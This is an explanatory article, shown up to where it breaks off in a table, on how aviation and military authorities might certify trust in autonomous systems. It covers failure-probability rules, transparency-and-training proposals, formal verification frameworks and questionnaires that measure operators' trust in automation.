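# Certifying trust in autonomous systems: what trust evidence can add to the assurance of aviation and military automation

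## What does certifying an aircraft system involve, and why did trust enter the discussion?

Certifiable trust is a research goal in military and civil aviation. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets the standard for its use. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what someone or something else does, and for a long time it was studied mostly by psychologists. In 2010 the US Air Force combined the two terms while looking for a way to approve autonomous systems, meaning aircraft and software that can respond to situations their designers did not program them to handle. The usual approval methods work poorly for such systems. Researchers have since proposed measuring the trust that pilots and operators have in a system, shaping it through design and training, and using it as part of the evidence for approval.

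### What an authority certifies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in Europe. Armed forces generally have their own airworthiness authorities. An aircraft's certificate does not by itself allow anyone to fly it. The pilot also needs a certificate, and the operating company may need one, according to *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a National Research Council study of the obstacles to more autonomous civil aircraft. Authorities therefore examine the aircraft and the pilot separately, which worked well while aircraft made few decisions of their own.

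For a large aeroplane, the safety work starts with a hazard assessment. Engineers list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped doing it, or did it at the wrong moment. They then classify each failure condition by its effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is, roughly, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The class determines how much analysis the applicant must submit to the authority. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on system safety, the most severe classes require the most thorough analysis, and the quantitative part of that analysis is a calculation of average probability per flight hour.

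The more severe a failure's effect, the rarer the failure must be. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024), a training firm that restates the European guidance, puts at no more than one per billion flight hours (1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour). In a second article, Sassofia (2024) explains that an "extremely remote" failure may occur a few times in the operational life of all the aeroplanes of a type, while an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all in that time.

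The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the one-in-a-billion figure is derived. The overall goal is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft is assumed, as a round number, to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. In that time, one catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, and all 100 together would cause about nine accidents. No manufacturer can fly a billion hours before approval, so applicants calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and the way the parts combine.

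Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the US guidance, a single failure, however improbable, should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers must also assume further failures during the same flight, including hidden ones, unless their combination with the first is extremely improbable.

Failure rates are hard to apply to software. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a programming error is present from the first day and causes trouble whenever a particular input triggers it. Authorities therefore assess how rigorously a company develops its software instead of asking for a failure rate. Under DO-178B, the industry guidance that the FAA long used and that DO-178C has since succeeded, software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition is level A. The requirements become lighter down to level E, for software with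 no effect on safety. The National Research Council called the approach laborious because it involves extensive examination and testing of every logic path. Programmers of safety-critical code also follow strict style rules. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) cites the coding standards of the Joint Strike Fighter, under which no routine may call itself and every variable must receive a meaningful value as soon as it exists. Such rules keep a program easy to examine, but Lyons and colleagues judge that they also rule out all but the simplest automation.

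Verification and validation take place throughout the certification process. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it serves its intended use. For example, suppose the specification for a cockpit device that warns of high ground ahead requires a warning 20 seconds before impact. A device that gives the warning at 20 seconds passes verification, but it fails validation if pilots need 25 seconds to react and climb away.

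An applicant can combine all this material in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions behind the reasoning and the faults that the engineers considered. An argument that a system is safe to fly in clear weather, for example, does not show that it is safe to fly in icing.

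### Where autonomy strains the scheme

Testing depends on trying a fair share of the situations a system will meet. In *Technology Horizons* (2010), the US Air Force's vision for research up to 2030, its then chief scientist, Werner Dahm, wrote that highly adaptive systems have a nearly infinite number of possible input states, of which testers can reach only a negligible fraction. He concluded that existing methods could not verify such systems, and that nobody could certify them for anything beyond comparatively trivial uses.

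Testing every combination of inputs is infeasible even for a modest component. A component with ten inputs, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10³⁰ combinations. At a million tests a second, trying each one once would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years, some two million times the age of the universe. If the component's output also depends on earlier inputs, the number of cases grows further with every step.

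Engineers have always tested aircraft at a limited number of points. Because a wing behaves smoothly, they can infer a good deal about how it behaves between two nearby speeds from tests at those speeds. Lee Pike, a researcher at the software firm Galois, told FlightGlobal that this does not work for software, which is discrete, so changing a single bit can completely change what a program does. Pike added that better verification tools already existed and could in theory provide confidence in more autonomous systems, but that the aerospace community did not yet trust the tools.

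The system's behaviour may also vary, which makes certification harder. The National Research Council distinguished adaptive systems from nondeterministic ones. An adaptive system learns from experience, so its response to the same input changes over time. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs even if it learns nothing, because of chance effects within it or in its surroundings. Conventional verification assumes that a given input leads to a predictable output, and Lyons and colleagues note that the military and civil safety standards they examined, MIL-STD-882D and SAE ARP 4761, imply the same for safety-critical software. Without that assumption, passing a test is weaker evidence of how the system will behave later. The Council's committee suggested judging such systems by whether they consistently produce acceptable outcomes over a representative set of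 conditions, though it doubted that even a statistical evaluation would be enough. In 2014 the field had no accepted practice, but regulators have since begun to write rules for machine learning.

Test ranges face the same problem in practice. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force report to the Pentagon, explains that range staff use an unmanned vehicle's scripted path to work out in advance the area it must stay inside. If the vehicle leaves the path, they often abort the test, and in many cases the termination system damages or destroys the vehicle. A range safety officer therefore has trouble telling an aircraft that has sensibly chosen another route from one that has malfunctioned.

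The last strain concerns the pilot. Existing approvals depend on a competent person being there when something happens that engineers did not foresee. The National Research Council quoted a 2013 FAA working group, which found that pilots frequently mitigate safety and operational risks and that the aviation system is designed to rely on their doing so. The group also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and may be reluctant to step in. Lyons and colleagues argue that the benefits of letting the machine decide will never arrive if the safety argument rests on a human who catches whatever the tests missed. A safety argument without that human needs another way to cover the untested cases, while one that keeps the human depends on whether that person will use the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

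### Trust and the terms around it

That dependence on a person's judgement made trust, until then a topic for psychologists, a concern for people who certify aircraft. Most researchers in this field start from a definition that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) developed for organisations. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. They distinguished trust from trustworthiness, the qualities in the other party that give grounds for it. For a machine, trustworthiness means the properties that would justify trusting it for a given task and setting. Lyons and colleagues add that verification and validation aim to remove risk, while trust is the acceptance of risk. This difference helps to explain why engineers and psychologists so often misunderstand each other.

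Reliance is the behaviour of using a system, leaving it on, or letting it act unchecked. Compliance is narrower and means following an alert or instruction. Lee and See (2004), in a review of research on trust in automation, made appropriate reliance the aim and asked whether a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do in the situation at hand. More trust than the performance justifies is overtrust, and less is undertrust. Lyons and colleagues take their terms for the resulting behaviour from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), with misuse meaning too much reliance on technology and disuse meaning too little.

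The terrain warning system can show how these terms differ. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns the crew to pull up if a hill is in the way.

- Its trustworthiness at a particular airport depends on how accurate the map and the position are there.
- The captain's trust is how far the captain is willing to stake the flight on the device.
- If the captain stops checking the chart on a night approach because the device is silent, that is reliance.
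- If the alarm sounds and the captain climbs, that is compliance.
- A captain whose trust is calibrated has high confidence in the device at a large airport with a good map, and much less at a remote strip where the map is old.

Trust, behaviour and the system's accuracy can vary independently. A captain who thinks the device is a nuisance may still climb at every alarm because the airline requires it, which is compliance without much trust. Another may trust it completely and still check the chart out of habit. Neither captain's opinion affects how accurate the device's map is. Lyons and colleagues call reliance the behavioural manifestation of trust, which is a little too simple, because rules, workload and the lack of an alternative also affect what people do. Any inference from behaviour to trust, or from trust to behaviour, has to allow for these other influences.

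### How "certifiable trust" became a goal

The Air Force wanted to do more with fewer people, but its unmanned aircraft still needed many people to operate. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, had told an audience of air chiefs that a single continuous patrol by four MQ-9 drones required 185 people, FlightGlobal reported. In the US Air Force's document, Dahm argued that much greater autonomy could reduce such numbers and was already technically within reach, but that the difficulty of getting it approved was holding it back. He called the development of methods for establishing "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" the greatest technical barrier of the near and middle term. He also argued that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without any such proof, and so gain an advantage that the United States was denying itself.

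Dahm mainly used "trust" to mean the confidence that good verification and validation would bring. In an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011), Dahm said that American regulators would not let highly adaptive systems fly without proof that they worked, that brute-force testing of every possibility was "out of the question", and that designers would have to build software that tests itself. Dahm also proposed redefining what counts as an adequately verified system, and thought the problem would be much more manageable if people accepted a tiny amount of risk. Unlike the others, this last suggestion would change the standard as well as the evidence.

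However, "trust" already had a second meaning in 2010. One of the four "grand challenges" in *Technology Horizons* was to build trusted decision-making systems and demonstrate them by 2017 in a realistic simulation of an air operations centre, the headquarters from which commanders direct an air campaign. Researchers were to develop verification methods that could give levels of confidence across all the states of a system. They were also to quantify "levels of trust" in the systems and compare these with the results of the demonstration. This comparison makes sense only if trust and performance are separate quantities. The challenge did not specify whose trust researchers should measure, or how.

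Two years later, the Defense Science Board task force considered the problem from the perspective of people in the field. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had forced the services to deploy prototypes, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. The task force wrote that, for commanders and operators, the resulting difficulties amounted to a lack of trust that the autonomous functions would work as intended in all situations. It recommended research into methods for confirming that a system will perform as intended and for "measuring the user's trust in the system". The executive summary lists these as separate aims, but the later chapter on testing combines them into one item, measuring trust that the system will interact with its supervisor as intended, which could refer to either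 the system's performance or the user's trust.

The task force also wanted training that explicitly builds trust. This is sound advice if the system deserves more trust than it gets, but otherwise such training would produce overtrust. The Defense Science Board was more careful in its 2016 study of autonomy, which described the need to build trust in autonomous systems while also improving their trustworthiness.

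The phrase soon spread to civil aviation. In *Article on 'Certifiable Trust'*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, NASA researcher Holloway (2014) pointed to an *Aviation Week* piece with "certifiable trust" in its headline and to the new study by the National Research Council. The study's committee listed trust as a separate barrier, alongside verification and validation and the certification process. It stated that verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient" for stakeholders to trust advanced systems that adapt or behave nondeterministically. Trust is a perceived characteristic that people form through evidence and experience. The committee expected people to come to trust these machines somewhat as they come to trust other people or organisations, by estimating the limits of what the other will do, including in unforeseen circumstances.

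Stakeholders include passengers. The committee cited a 2011 survey in which 8 percent of the public supported passenger flights by autonomous aircraft with no pilot on board, while 77 percent supported them if a pilot on board could intervene in an emergency. Certifying bodies are also stakeholders. The committee wrote that they would need to acquire and maintain trust in the judgements that adaptive systems make, and that the certification community did not yet know how to do this or which criteria to apply. It cited the rules for twin-engine airliners as a precedent. As confidence in engines and other systems grew, the FAA let airlines fly these aircraft on routes that took them progressively further from a diversion airport.

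"Certifiable trust" therefore has two meanings, and writers on the subject switch between them, often without saying so. It can mean a certifier's justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, which is a finding about the system based on analysis, test results and service records. It can also mean the trust an operator actually has in the system, which researchers measure through questionnaires, interviews and observed use, then compare with some standard. That is a finding about a person. A terrain warning device might fully satisfy the authority even though pilots switch it off because it sounds too often. Pilots might also trust a device that has a fault none of them has yet encountered.

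The two readings overlap wherever the safety argument includes a human response. If a certifier gives credit for a warning on the assumption that pilots will obey it, the certifier must also establish whether they do, and their obedience depends partly on their trust. Lyons and colleagues based their 2017 proposal on this connection between operator trust and system certification, and offered it as an addition to existing software requirements.

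## What has been proposed as a way to certify trust?

In a 2017 article, Joseph Lyons and colleagues proposed a two-step procedure for certifying trust. Lyons, a psychologist, and his co-author Matthew Clark, an engineer, both worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the procedure applies the engineering terms "verify" and "validate" to trust. Developers first verify that a system is trustworthy by making its purpose, reasoning and limits visible. Operators then validate their trust in the system by working with it in increasingly difficult scenarios.

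The procedure is based on the observation that people in different roles need different evidence. A designer can read the code, a tester sees how the system performs on a test range, and a user has only the display, the training course and the system's behavior during use. Lyons and colleagues wanted all three to examine the system during verification and validation and make an informed decision about whether to rely on it.

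### Verifying trustworthiness through transparency

Transparency usually means information that lets a person see a system's purpose, reasoning, limits and next action. Lyons had proposed a broader version in 2013, which also covers the way a person and a machine share their work. The 2017 article divides it into factors:

- Intention is the system's purpose, its priorities and its manner of dealing with people. An operator should know, for example, whether it will interrupt a task to reduce a risk.
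- Environment is what the system registers about its surroundings, such as weather, terrain or the strength of a data link, and how these conditions limit it.
- Task is what the system is working on, how far it has got and whether it has made a mistake. A car's satellite navigation provides this information when it shows the route and displays "recalculating" after a missed turn.
- Analytic is how the system calculates its answers and why it might get them wrong.
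- Teamwork is the division of labour between person and machine, including the points at which control passes from one to the other.

The article's table of recommendations includes a sixth factor, human state, but every cell in its row is marked as not covered. This factor presumably concerns what the system can detect about its operator, such as fatigue or overload. The omission matters for certification because an overloaded operator has little time to check what a system recommends.

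For each of the other five factors, the table lists separate demands for the designer, the tester and the user. The designer mostly has to show that behaviour is traceable to code or to sensor inputs. The tester has to show that the system performs properly in a wide variety of scenarios. The user's entries are about understanding, such as whether the interface and training let the user anticipate the system's next action.

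Lyons and colleagues warn that details of a system's calculations can overload a busy operator or confuse a novice, so they would teach most of the analytic material in training and keep it off the display. To show that timing also matters, they describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual building and then, in a simulated emergency, offered to lead them to an exit. People who had seen the robot take wrong turns tended not to follow it. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake made no difference, but the same words just before the person chose an exit restored trust completely.

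The robot's ability to find its way was the same in both cases, so the well-timed message had raised people's trust without making the robot more trustworthy. A certifier would therefore need evidence that a transparency feature helps people tell good performance from bad. Evidence that the feature raises trust would not be enough, because a persuasive but faulty machine could also raise trust.

### Validating trust through training

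The second step uses instructional scaffolding, a teaching method in which learners get extra help at first, then less help and harder exercises as their skill grows. Lyons and colleagues chose it because experts judge a system's trustworthiness better than novices do, and a new system has hardly any experts. The training is meant to produce experts soon enough to help evaluate the system.

Trainees begin with basic instruction on the transparency factors and then work alongside the system in simple scenarios. An instructor, or the training software, may slow the action down, point out information the trainee has overlooked, or ask the trainee to explain why the system acted as it did. Later scenarios provide less of this support and present harder conditions. The data link may degrade, sensors may give incomplete or contradictory readings, or two of the system's goals may conflict. Scenarios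 should also include some tasks that the system does badly. The training can also track the system's true reliability and show it to trainees at important decision points or at the end of a scenario. By the end, trainees should be able to tell in which conditions they can trust the system.

This is a good description of how to teach calibrated trust, but it is less clear what the exercise validates. Lyons and colleagues write in one passage of validating the operator's trust, and in another of using operators' perceptions to validate the system's trustworthiness. They also want the scenarios to test whether the system follows the governing principles in its code. Trainees' confidence cannot replace that test, because they could finish with complete confidence in a system whose one serious fault never appeared in a scenario.

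Teaching and testing also call for different scenarios. A good course includes many failures, because trainees learn a system's limits by watching it reach them. A test that estimates how often the system fails in service needs a mix of cases that resembles service, where failures may be very rare. A developer could run both sets of scenarios in the same simulator, but should not treat results from one set as results from the other.

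### An emergency landing planner as an example

Lyons and colleagues mention NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, software for damaged aircraft, as a system that could keep its operator informed about damage and weather. A hypothetical planner of the same kind shows what their table would require, though they do not apply the table to NASA's planner themselves.

Suppose a hydraulic leak limits an airliner to gentle turns and means it needs a long runway. The nearest airport is 30 miles away, with a short runway and a strong crosswind. Another, 80 miles away, has a long runway and light winds. The planner recommends the farther one. The table below applies three of the factors to this case.

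| Factor | What the designer must be able to show | What the tester must be able to show | What the pilot must be able to see or learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The damage sensors and weather feed are accurate across a representative sample of the specified conditions, and sensitive enough to changes to warn the pilot | The same accuracy holds in tests, and changes in the data correspond to real changes, such as a shift in the wind | Where the damage and weather data come from, and that the ranking is less dependable when a weather report is old |
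| Analytic | The ranking is traceable to particular code, such as the rule that weighs runway length against flying time | Across varied emergencies, the planner balances the risk to passengers against the risk to people on the ground as its designers intended | Why the farther airport ranked first, and what could make that ranking wrong |
| Teamwork | Each transfer of a decision between planner and pilot is traceable to a sensor input, such as the loss of damage data | Transfers happen at sensible moments in varied scenarios, and not in the last seconds of an approach | Who chooses the runway, who flies the route, and when it is safe to take over |

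Most of the entries for the designer and tester are ordinary engineering requirements, and they raise the same difficulties that prompted the search for new methods. Someone still has to decide what counts as a representative sample of damage and weather. Traceability to code is hardest to achieve in systems that learn, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most promising techniques, including neural networks, are among the least naturally understandable.

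The pilot's column is the new part, but an inspector could check much of it by looking at the display and the training syllabus, without measuring anyone's trust. To find out whether pilots have understood, a tester would have to watch them use the planner. In one trial, the weather report for the farther airport might be two hours old and a storm have arrived since, so the pilot should question the recommendation. In a matching trial, the report would be current and the recommendation right. Both trials are necessary because a pilot who distrusts the planner and rejects every recommendation would do well in the first.

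### What a certification method would need

Lyons and colleagues present their design requirements as an addition to the existing ones, but they also propose that these will "potentially reduce the burden" of verification, validation and certification. Both can be true if transparency makes the existing work easier. A reviewer who can trace a strange recommendation to the rule behind it may need less time to judge it, and Lyons and colleagues suggest that testers would benefit from tools for inspecting a system's reasoning. It is harder to see how the trust results could reduce the burden, because pilots' appropriate use of the planner is evidence about the pilots and the display and would not replace an analysis of the planner's software. They do not name any existing test or analysis that an applicant could omit.

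It also does not set a pass mark, a sample size or a rule for combining trust results with failure rates. An authority could not approve or refuse anything without these. The first step would be to define a quantity to measure. For the landing planner, it would be enough to measure how often pilots accept a bad recommendation and how often they reject a good one.

A rule for combining them with the planner's own error rate could then look like this. Let *e* be the chance that the planner recommends an unsafe runway, *a* the chance that the pilot accepts such a recommendation, *r* the chance that the pilot rejects a good one, and *b* the chance that the pilot's own choice after doing so is unsafe. If pilots who reject a bad recommendation always find a safe runway, which is generous, then:

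chance of an unsafe choice = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *b*

An invented example shows why a trust score alone is not enough to judge safety. A planner is wrong in 2 percent of emergencies. Pilots accept 60 percent of its bad recommendations and reject 10 percent of its good ones, and one in ten of their own choices is unsafe. Accepting bad advice then leads to an unsafe choice in 1.2 percent of emergencies, and rejecting good advice does so in 0.98 percent, for a total of about 2.2 percent. If a course on the planner's weaknesses halves the acceptance of bad advice to 30 percent but doubles the rejection of good advice to 20 percent, the total rises to about 2.6 percent. The aircraft is less safe even though the pilots catch more of the planner's errors. The same change in pilots' behaviour would improve safety if the planner were wrong more often.

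A pass mark also determines how many trials are needed. To show with 95 percent confidence that pilots accept fewer than 5 percent of bad recommendations, a tester would need 59 independent trials with no acceptances, since 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. Fifty-nine trials with the same three pilots would not be independent. Allowing a few acceptances would require more trials.

The remaining additions concern how an applicant runs the trials. The pilots should resemble those who will fly with the system, and the final test should use unfamiliar scenarios with all support withdrawn. Someone other than the training team should score it, because instructors have an interest in their pupils' success. The approval would have to require equivalent training for pilots in service, or the trial results would not apply to them. It would also need a rule for repeating the trials after a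 software change.

Later work fills part of the gap on transparency. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard from the engineering body IEEE that sets measurable, testable levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups. An assessor can use it to determine which level a system meets, which the 2017 table does not allow. However, the standard covers only transparency. Chance and colleagues treat trustworthiness as the outcome of an objective assessment against standards and deliberately exclude users' trust. They also report that standards for some qualities, including adaptability and cooperation, still need work.

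### Certifying the decision-making

A different approach is to focus on the machine's decisions and leave out the operator's state of mind. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, with an independent body checking that a system complies with the regulations. The paper mainly concerns systems that make safety-critical decisions without human supervision, which may have no operator whose trust could be measured.

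Their framework divides a system into three layers. The reactions layer handles immediate control, like an autopilot keeping an aircraft level. The rules layer applies explicit rules for normal situations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer handles situations that the rules do not cover or in which following them would do harm. It corresponds roughly to what pilots call airmanship. In the landing example, the reactions layer would fly the damaged airliner, the rules layer would keep it out of closed airspace, and the principles layer would determine whether the emergency justified crossing that airspace.

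The separation lets engineers verify each layer with a suitable method. One method, model checking, explores every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system. An engineer might specify that the planner must never select a runway shorter than the aircraft's landing distance. The model checker then either confirms that this holds throughout the model or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to a violation. Ordinary testing cannot establish that bad behaviour is absent. Fisher and colleagues stress, though, that the result is only as accurate as the model and the requirement. If the model assumes that the brakes work but the leak has disabled them, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway even though the proof is correct.

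They also favour building the high-level part of a system as a "rational agent", software with explicit goals, beliefs and intentions. An assessor can then examine why it chose an action as well as what it did. A car might exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong value for the limit, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, and the two cases require different remedies.

Engineers need requirements before they can verify anything, and Fisher and colleagues propose deriving them from the way authorities license people. They start with what a pilot's licence assesses, such as handling skill and knowledge of the rules, and look for an equivalent test for software. Simulated scenarios or formal proofs would be better than a written exam, because software can store all the answers without being able to apply them. Engineers would then list what examiners take for granted in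 a human. Examiners don't test whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off, or whether the pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, but an autonomous system has no such knowledge unless engineers provide it.

Regulators would also have to state their requirements more precisely. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller that must keep aircraft apart. It could satisfy that requirement by grounding every flight, so the specification must also set a minimum level of traffic.

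This framework comes closer to a certification method than the 2017 proposal does, because a model either satisfies a formal requirement or does not. It is weakest in the principles layer. Fisher and colleagues cite a project that formally verified an unmanned aircraft's decision-making against a subset of the rules of the air, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. For unexpected situations, they could point only to early work, such as a simple ethical ranking of outcomes, and they knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer. In 2020 they also listed verifying systems that learn as an open research problem. Existing approvals leave unforeseen situations to the pilot, and this framework does not yet offer a proven replacement.

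### Systems that help users judge them

A third approach builds the guidance into the machine. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. This differs from the assurance case that an applicant submits to an authority. To distinguish the two meanings, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use "hard assurances" for evidence from verification and validation and "soft assurances" for features meant to influence users.

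Their running example is an unmanned ground vehicle that has to escape a road network while a pursuer hunts it. Sensors along the roads detect the pursuer only occasionally and sometimes give false alarms. A human supervisor, who does not know in detail how the vehicle works, can approve or reject its plans. The vehicle might help the supervisor by displaying its estimated chance of escape, reporting that the sensor data look unusual, or explaining a turn.

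Some soft assurances are part of how a machine works. A vehicle that slows down whenever its estimated collision risk rises is safer, and also gives the people around it a signal. Others, such as a display of the vehicle's speed, do not affect its performance. Israelsen and Ahmed warn designers not to expect this second kind to influence users as dependably, because it leaves more to interpretation.

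One of the more ambitious ideas they survey is machine self-confidence, a single value from −1, for no confidence in achieving the mission, to 1, for complete confidence. It combines five assessments:

- whether the system's model fits the present situation
- how favourable the expected outcomes are
- how good its planning software is likely to be on this problem
- whether it has interpreted its orders correctly
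- how it performed on past missions

Researchers had developed only the second and third quantitatively when Israelsen and Ahmed wrote. A landing planner could show such a value beside each runway, but a planner with no data on a cracked flap might give a high value to a runway that the aircraft cannot reach. A certifier would need records showing that higher values go with better outcomes before crediting the display with any safety benefit.

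Users also respond to features that nobody designed as signals. Israelsen imagines a vehicle that has an excellent display of its planning competence, but also rust holes and loose panels that put the operator off. A designer who tests only the display would miss their effect. Much of the work on explanation and visualisation that Israelsen surveyed had not been tested for its effect on users' trust, so it showed what engineers thought users needed to know.

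Israelsen is more definite than Lyons and colleagues about what to measure, and argues that the aim should be appropriate behaviour, because people may report more trust without using a system any differently. For the ground vehicle, this would mean comparing how often the operator accepts a plan with how often acceptance is appropriate. The goal is not for the operator to accept every plan. This comparison is close to the pair of rates in the landing example, and it would give the 2017 proposal a quantity that an authority could use.

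### Who would hold the evidence

The three approaches would leave the evidence with different people. Under the 2017 proposal, the designer would have the links from behaviour to code, the tester would have the scenario results, and some of the remaining evidence would exist only as the experience of the people who took the training. Lyons and colleagues count certifiers among those who need evidence of their own, but their table has no column for certifiers. Someone would have to gather the evidence into a file that an authority could examine, including records of what each trainee did.

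In Fisher and colleagues' framework, the developer produces the models, requirements, proofs and test results, and an independent body checks them. Computer-checked proofs are useful here because another party can rerun them. The body must still be satisfied that the checking tools are correct, and companies may be reluctant to disclose commercially sensitive details. Users do not need to see this evidence. Fisher and colleagues suggest that explanations of safety-critical systems may need to focus more on showing regulators how a system operates and less on explaining individual actions to users.

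With algorithmic assurances, the system generates evidence during operation and shows it to the user when they are making a decision. A certification authority receives none of this evidence unless the developer records the displays, the user's responses and the outcomes. Israelsen and Ahmed note that developers could in principle also present hard assurances to users, though they seldom design these assurances for that purpose. A pilot with a damaged aircraft would benefit from knowing whether anyone had verified the planner for that kind of damage, but Israelsen found it unclear how a system could best convey this.

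## How is trust in a machine measured?

Trust is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it from things they can observe. They ask people about a system, watch what people do with it, or record bodily signals such as eye movements and heart rate. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures of these three kinds. The most common was a questionnaire that researchers had written for their own study, often with a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. Results from such questionnaires are hard to compare between studies.

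Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and validity. *Trust in automated vehicles* defines reliability as the extent to which a measure gives consistent findings, and validity as whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. An altimeter set to the wrong air pressure is reliable because it shows the same figure every time at a given height, but it is not valid because that figure is wrong by several hundred feet. A trust questionnaire can fail in the same way if people give consistent answers to questions that actually measure how much they like the display.

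### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate its twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are mostly favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". To get a single score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8 and average all twelve numbers. A pilot who rates every distrust statement 2 and every other statement 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) ÷ 12, or about 5.4.

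The trust scale developed by Jian and colleagues came into wide use with little evidence to support it. They asked people about single words connected with trust, grouped the words statistically, and turned them into statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database reported in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that the original paper met six of their thirteen criteria. The paper did not define trust or report any test of reliability or validity, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

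*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reported a fuller test 25 years later. A team from Australia's national science agency and two universities asked 270 Americans to read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app. Half read about a version that performed well and half about one that performed badly. The good versions scored much higher, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. A second study with another 270 people instead varied the system's integrity, roughly whether it acted fairly and in line with the user's goals, and found differences about as large.

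The answers were also highly consistent with one another. The usual index of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when all the items move together perfectly. When the items vary equally, it depends only on their number *k* and their average correlation *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The team found an alpha of 0.94 for the twelve statements, which corresponds to an average correlation between statements of only about 0.57. Long questionnaires can reach a high alpha even when their items are fairly varied. The team also made a short form from three statements, about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. Its alpha was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so it is close to asking a single question three times. The short form is quick enough to repeat during a task, but it cannot show why someone's trust has fallen.

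The same study gives a reason to doubt the single score. The distrust statements formed one statistical group and the favourable statements another, so people may trust and distrust a machine at the same time. If they do, averaging the two loses information. A pilot who finds a landing planner dependable but suspects that it hides its errors could get the same score as a pilot with no strong feelings about it. However, the team could not rule out that the two groups formed simply because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

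The scores may also be too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, examined whether the scale biases people towards favourable answers, and Kohn and colleagues list such a bias among its known weaknesses. This does little harm when researchers compare two versions of a system, because it affects both, but it would matter a great deal if an authority set a pass mark of, say, 5 out of 7. Researchers also often change the wording to suit their system, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) points out that such changes can easily undo a scale's validation.

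The second relevant questionnaire is the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton, Porter and colleagues published in 2020. Most of them have worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon. Four of the test's nine items concern the user's understanding of the system, such as its capabilities and limits, and five concern how well the system performs. In military-affiliated and civilian samples, the answers fell into these two groups, and scores on each group predicted scores on related questionnaires.

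This division is useful to a tester because low understanding calls for better training or a better display, while low confidence in performance may call for a better machine. But the understanding items measure whether people *think* they understand, so an operator who is confident but wrong about how a planner ranks airports would score well on them.

In April 2022 Porter and Fealing, also of the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommended TOAST for any user of any system, including for predicting misuse and disuse. Three months later they published an experiment, *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), that makes that recommendation hard to accept. In it, 294 people recruited online sorted pictures of live cartridges and empty casings, with an optional software aid called Helper that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. They completed TOAST before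 training, after a series of single decisions, and after a series of decisions in blocks of four, in which the penalty for an error varied.

The share of participants who did a block by hand followed a smooth curve as the penalty changed, and the curve accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the group averages. Participants took about 15 trials to settle on a level of reliance, which suggests that after two or three trials their reliance would still be changing, too early for a useful measurement. But the level each person settled on did not correlate with that person's final TOAST score.

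The stakes were tiny, since participants earned a dollar and could win at most one more, and pilots might behave differently. Still, this study directly tested whether trust scores predict real choices and found that they did not. The Australian studies do not offset this result, because their trust scores predicted only people's stated intention to use a system. Nobody in those studies used one, and the researchers called for tests of actual behaviour.

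### Behaviour

Watching people use a system avoids some of these problems. The observer does not have to interrupt the task, and every decision adds to the data. The table lists the main behavioural measures that Kohn and colleagues describe, each with its usual interpretation and another possible explanation.

| What researchers record | Usual interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
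| Switching the system off or overriding it | Distrust | Conditions changed and manual control suited them better |
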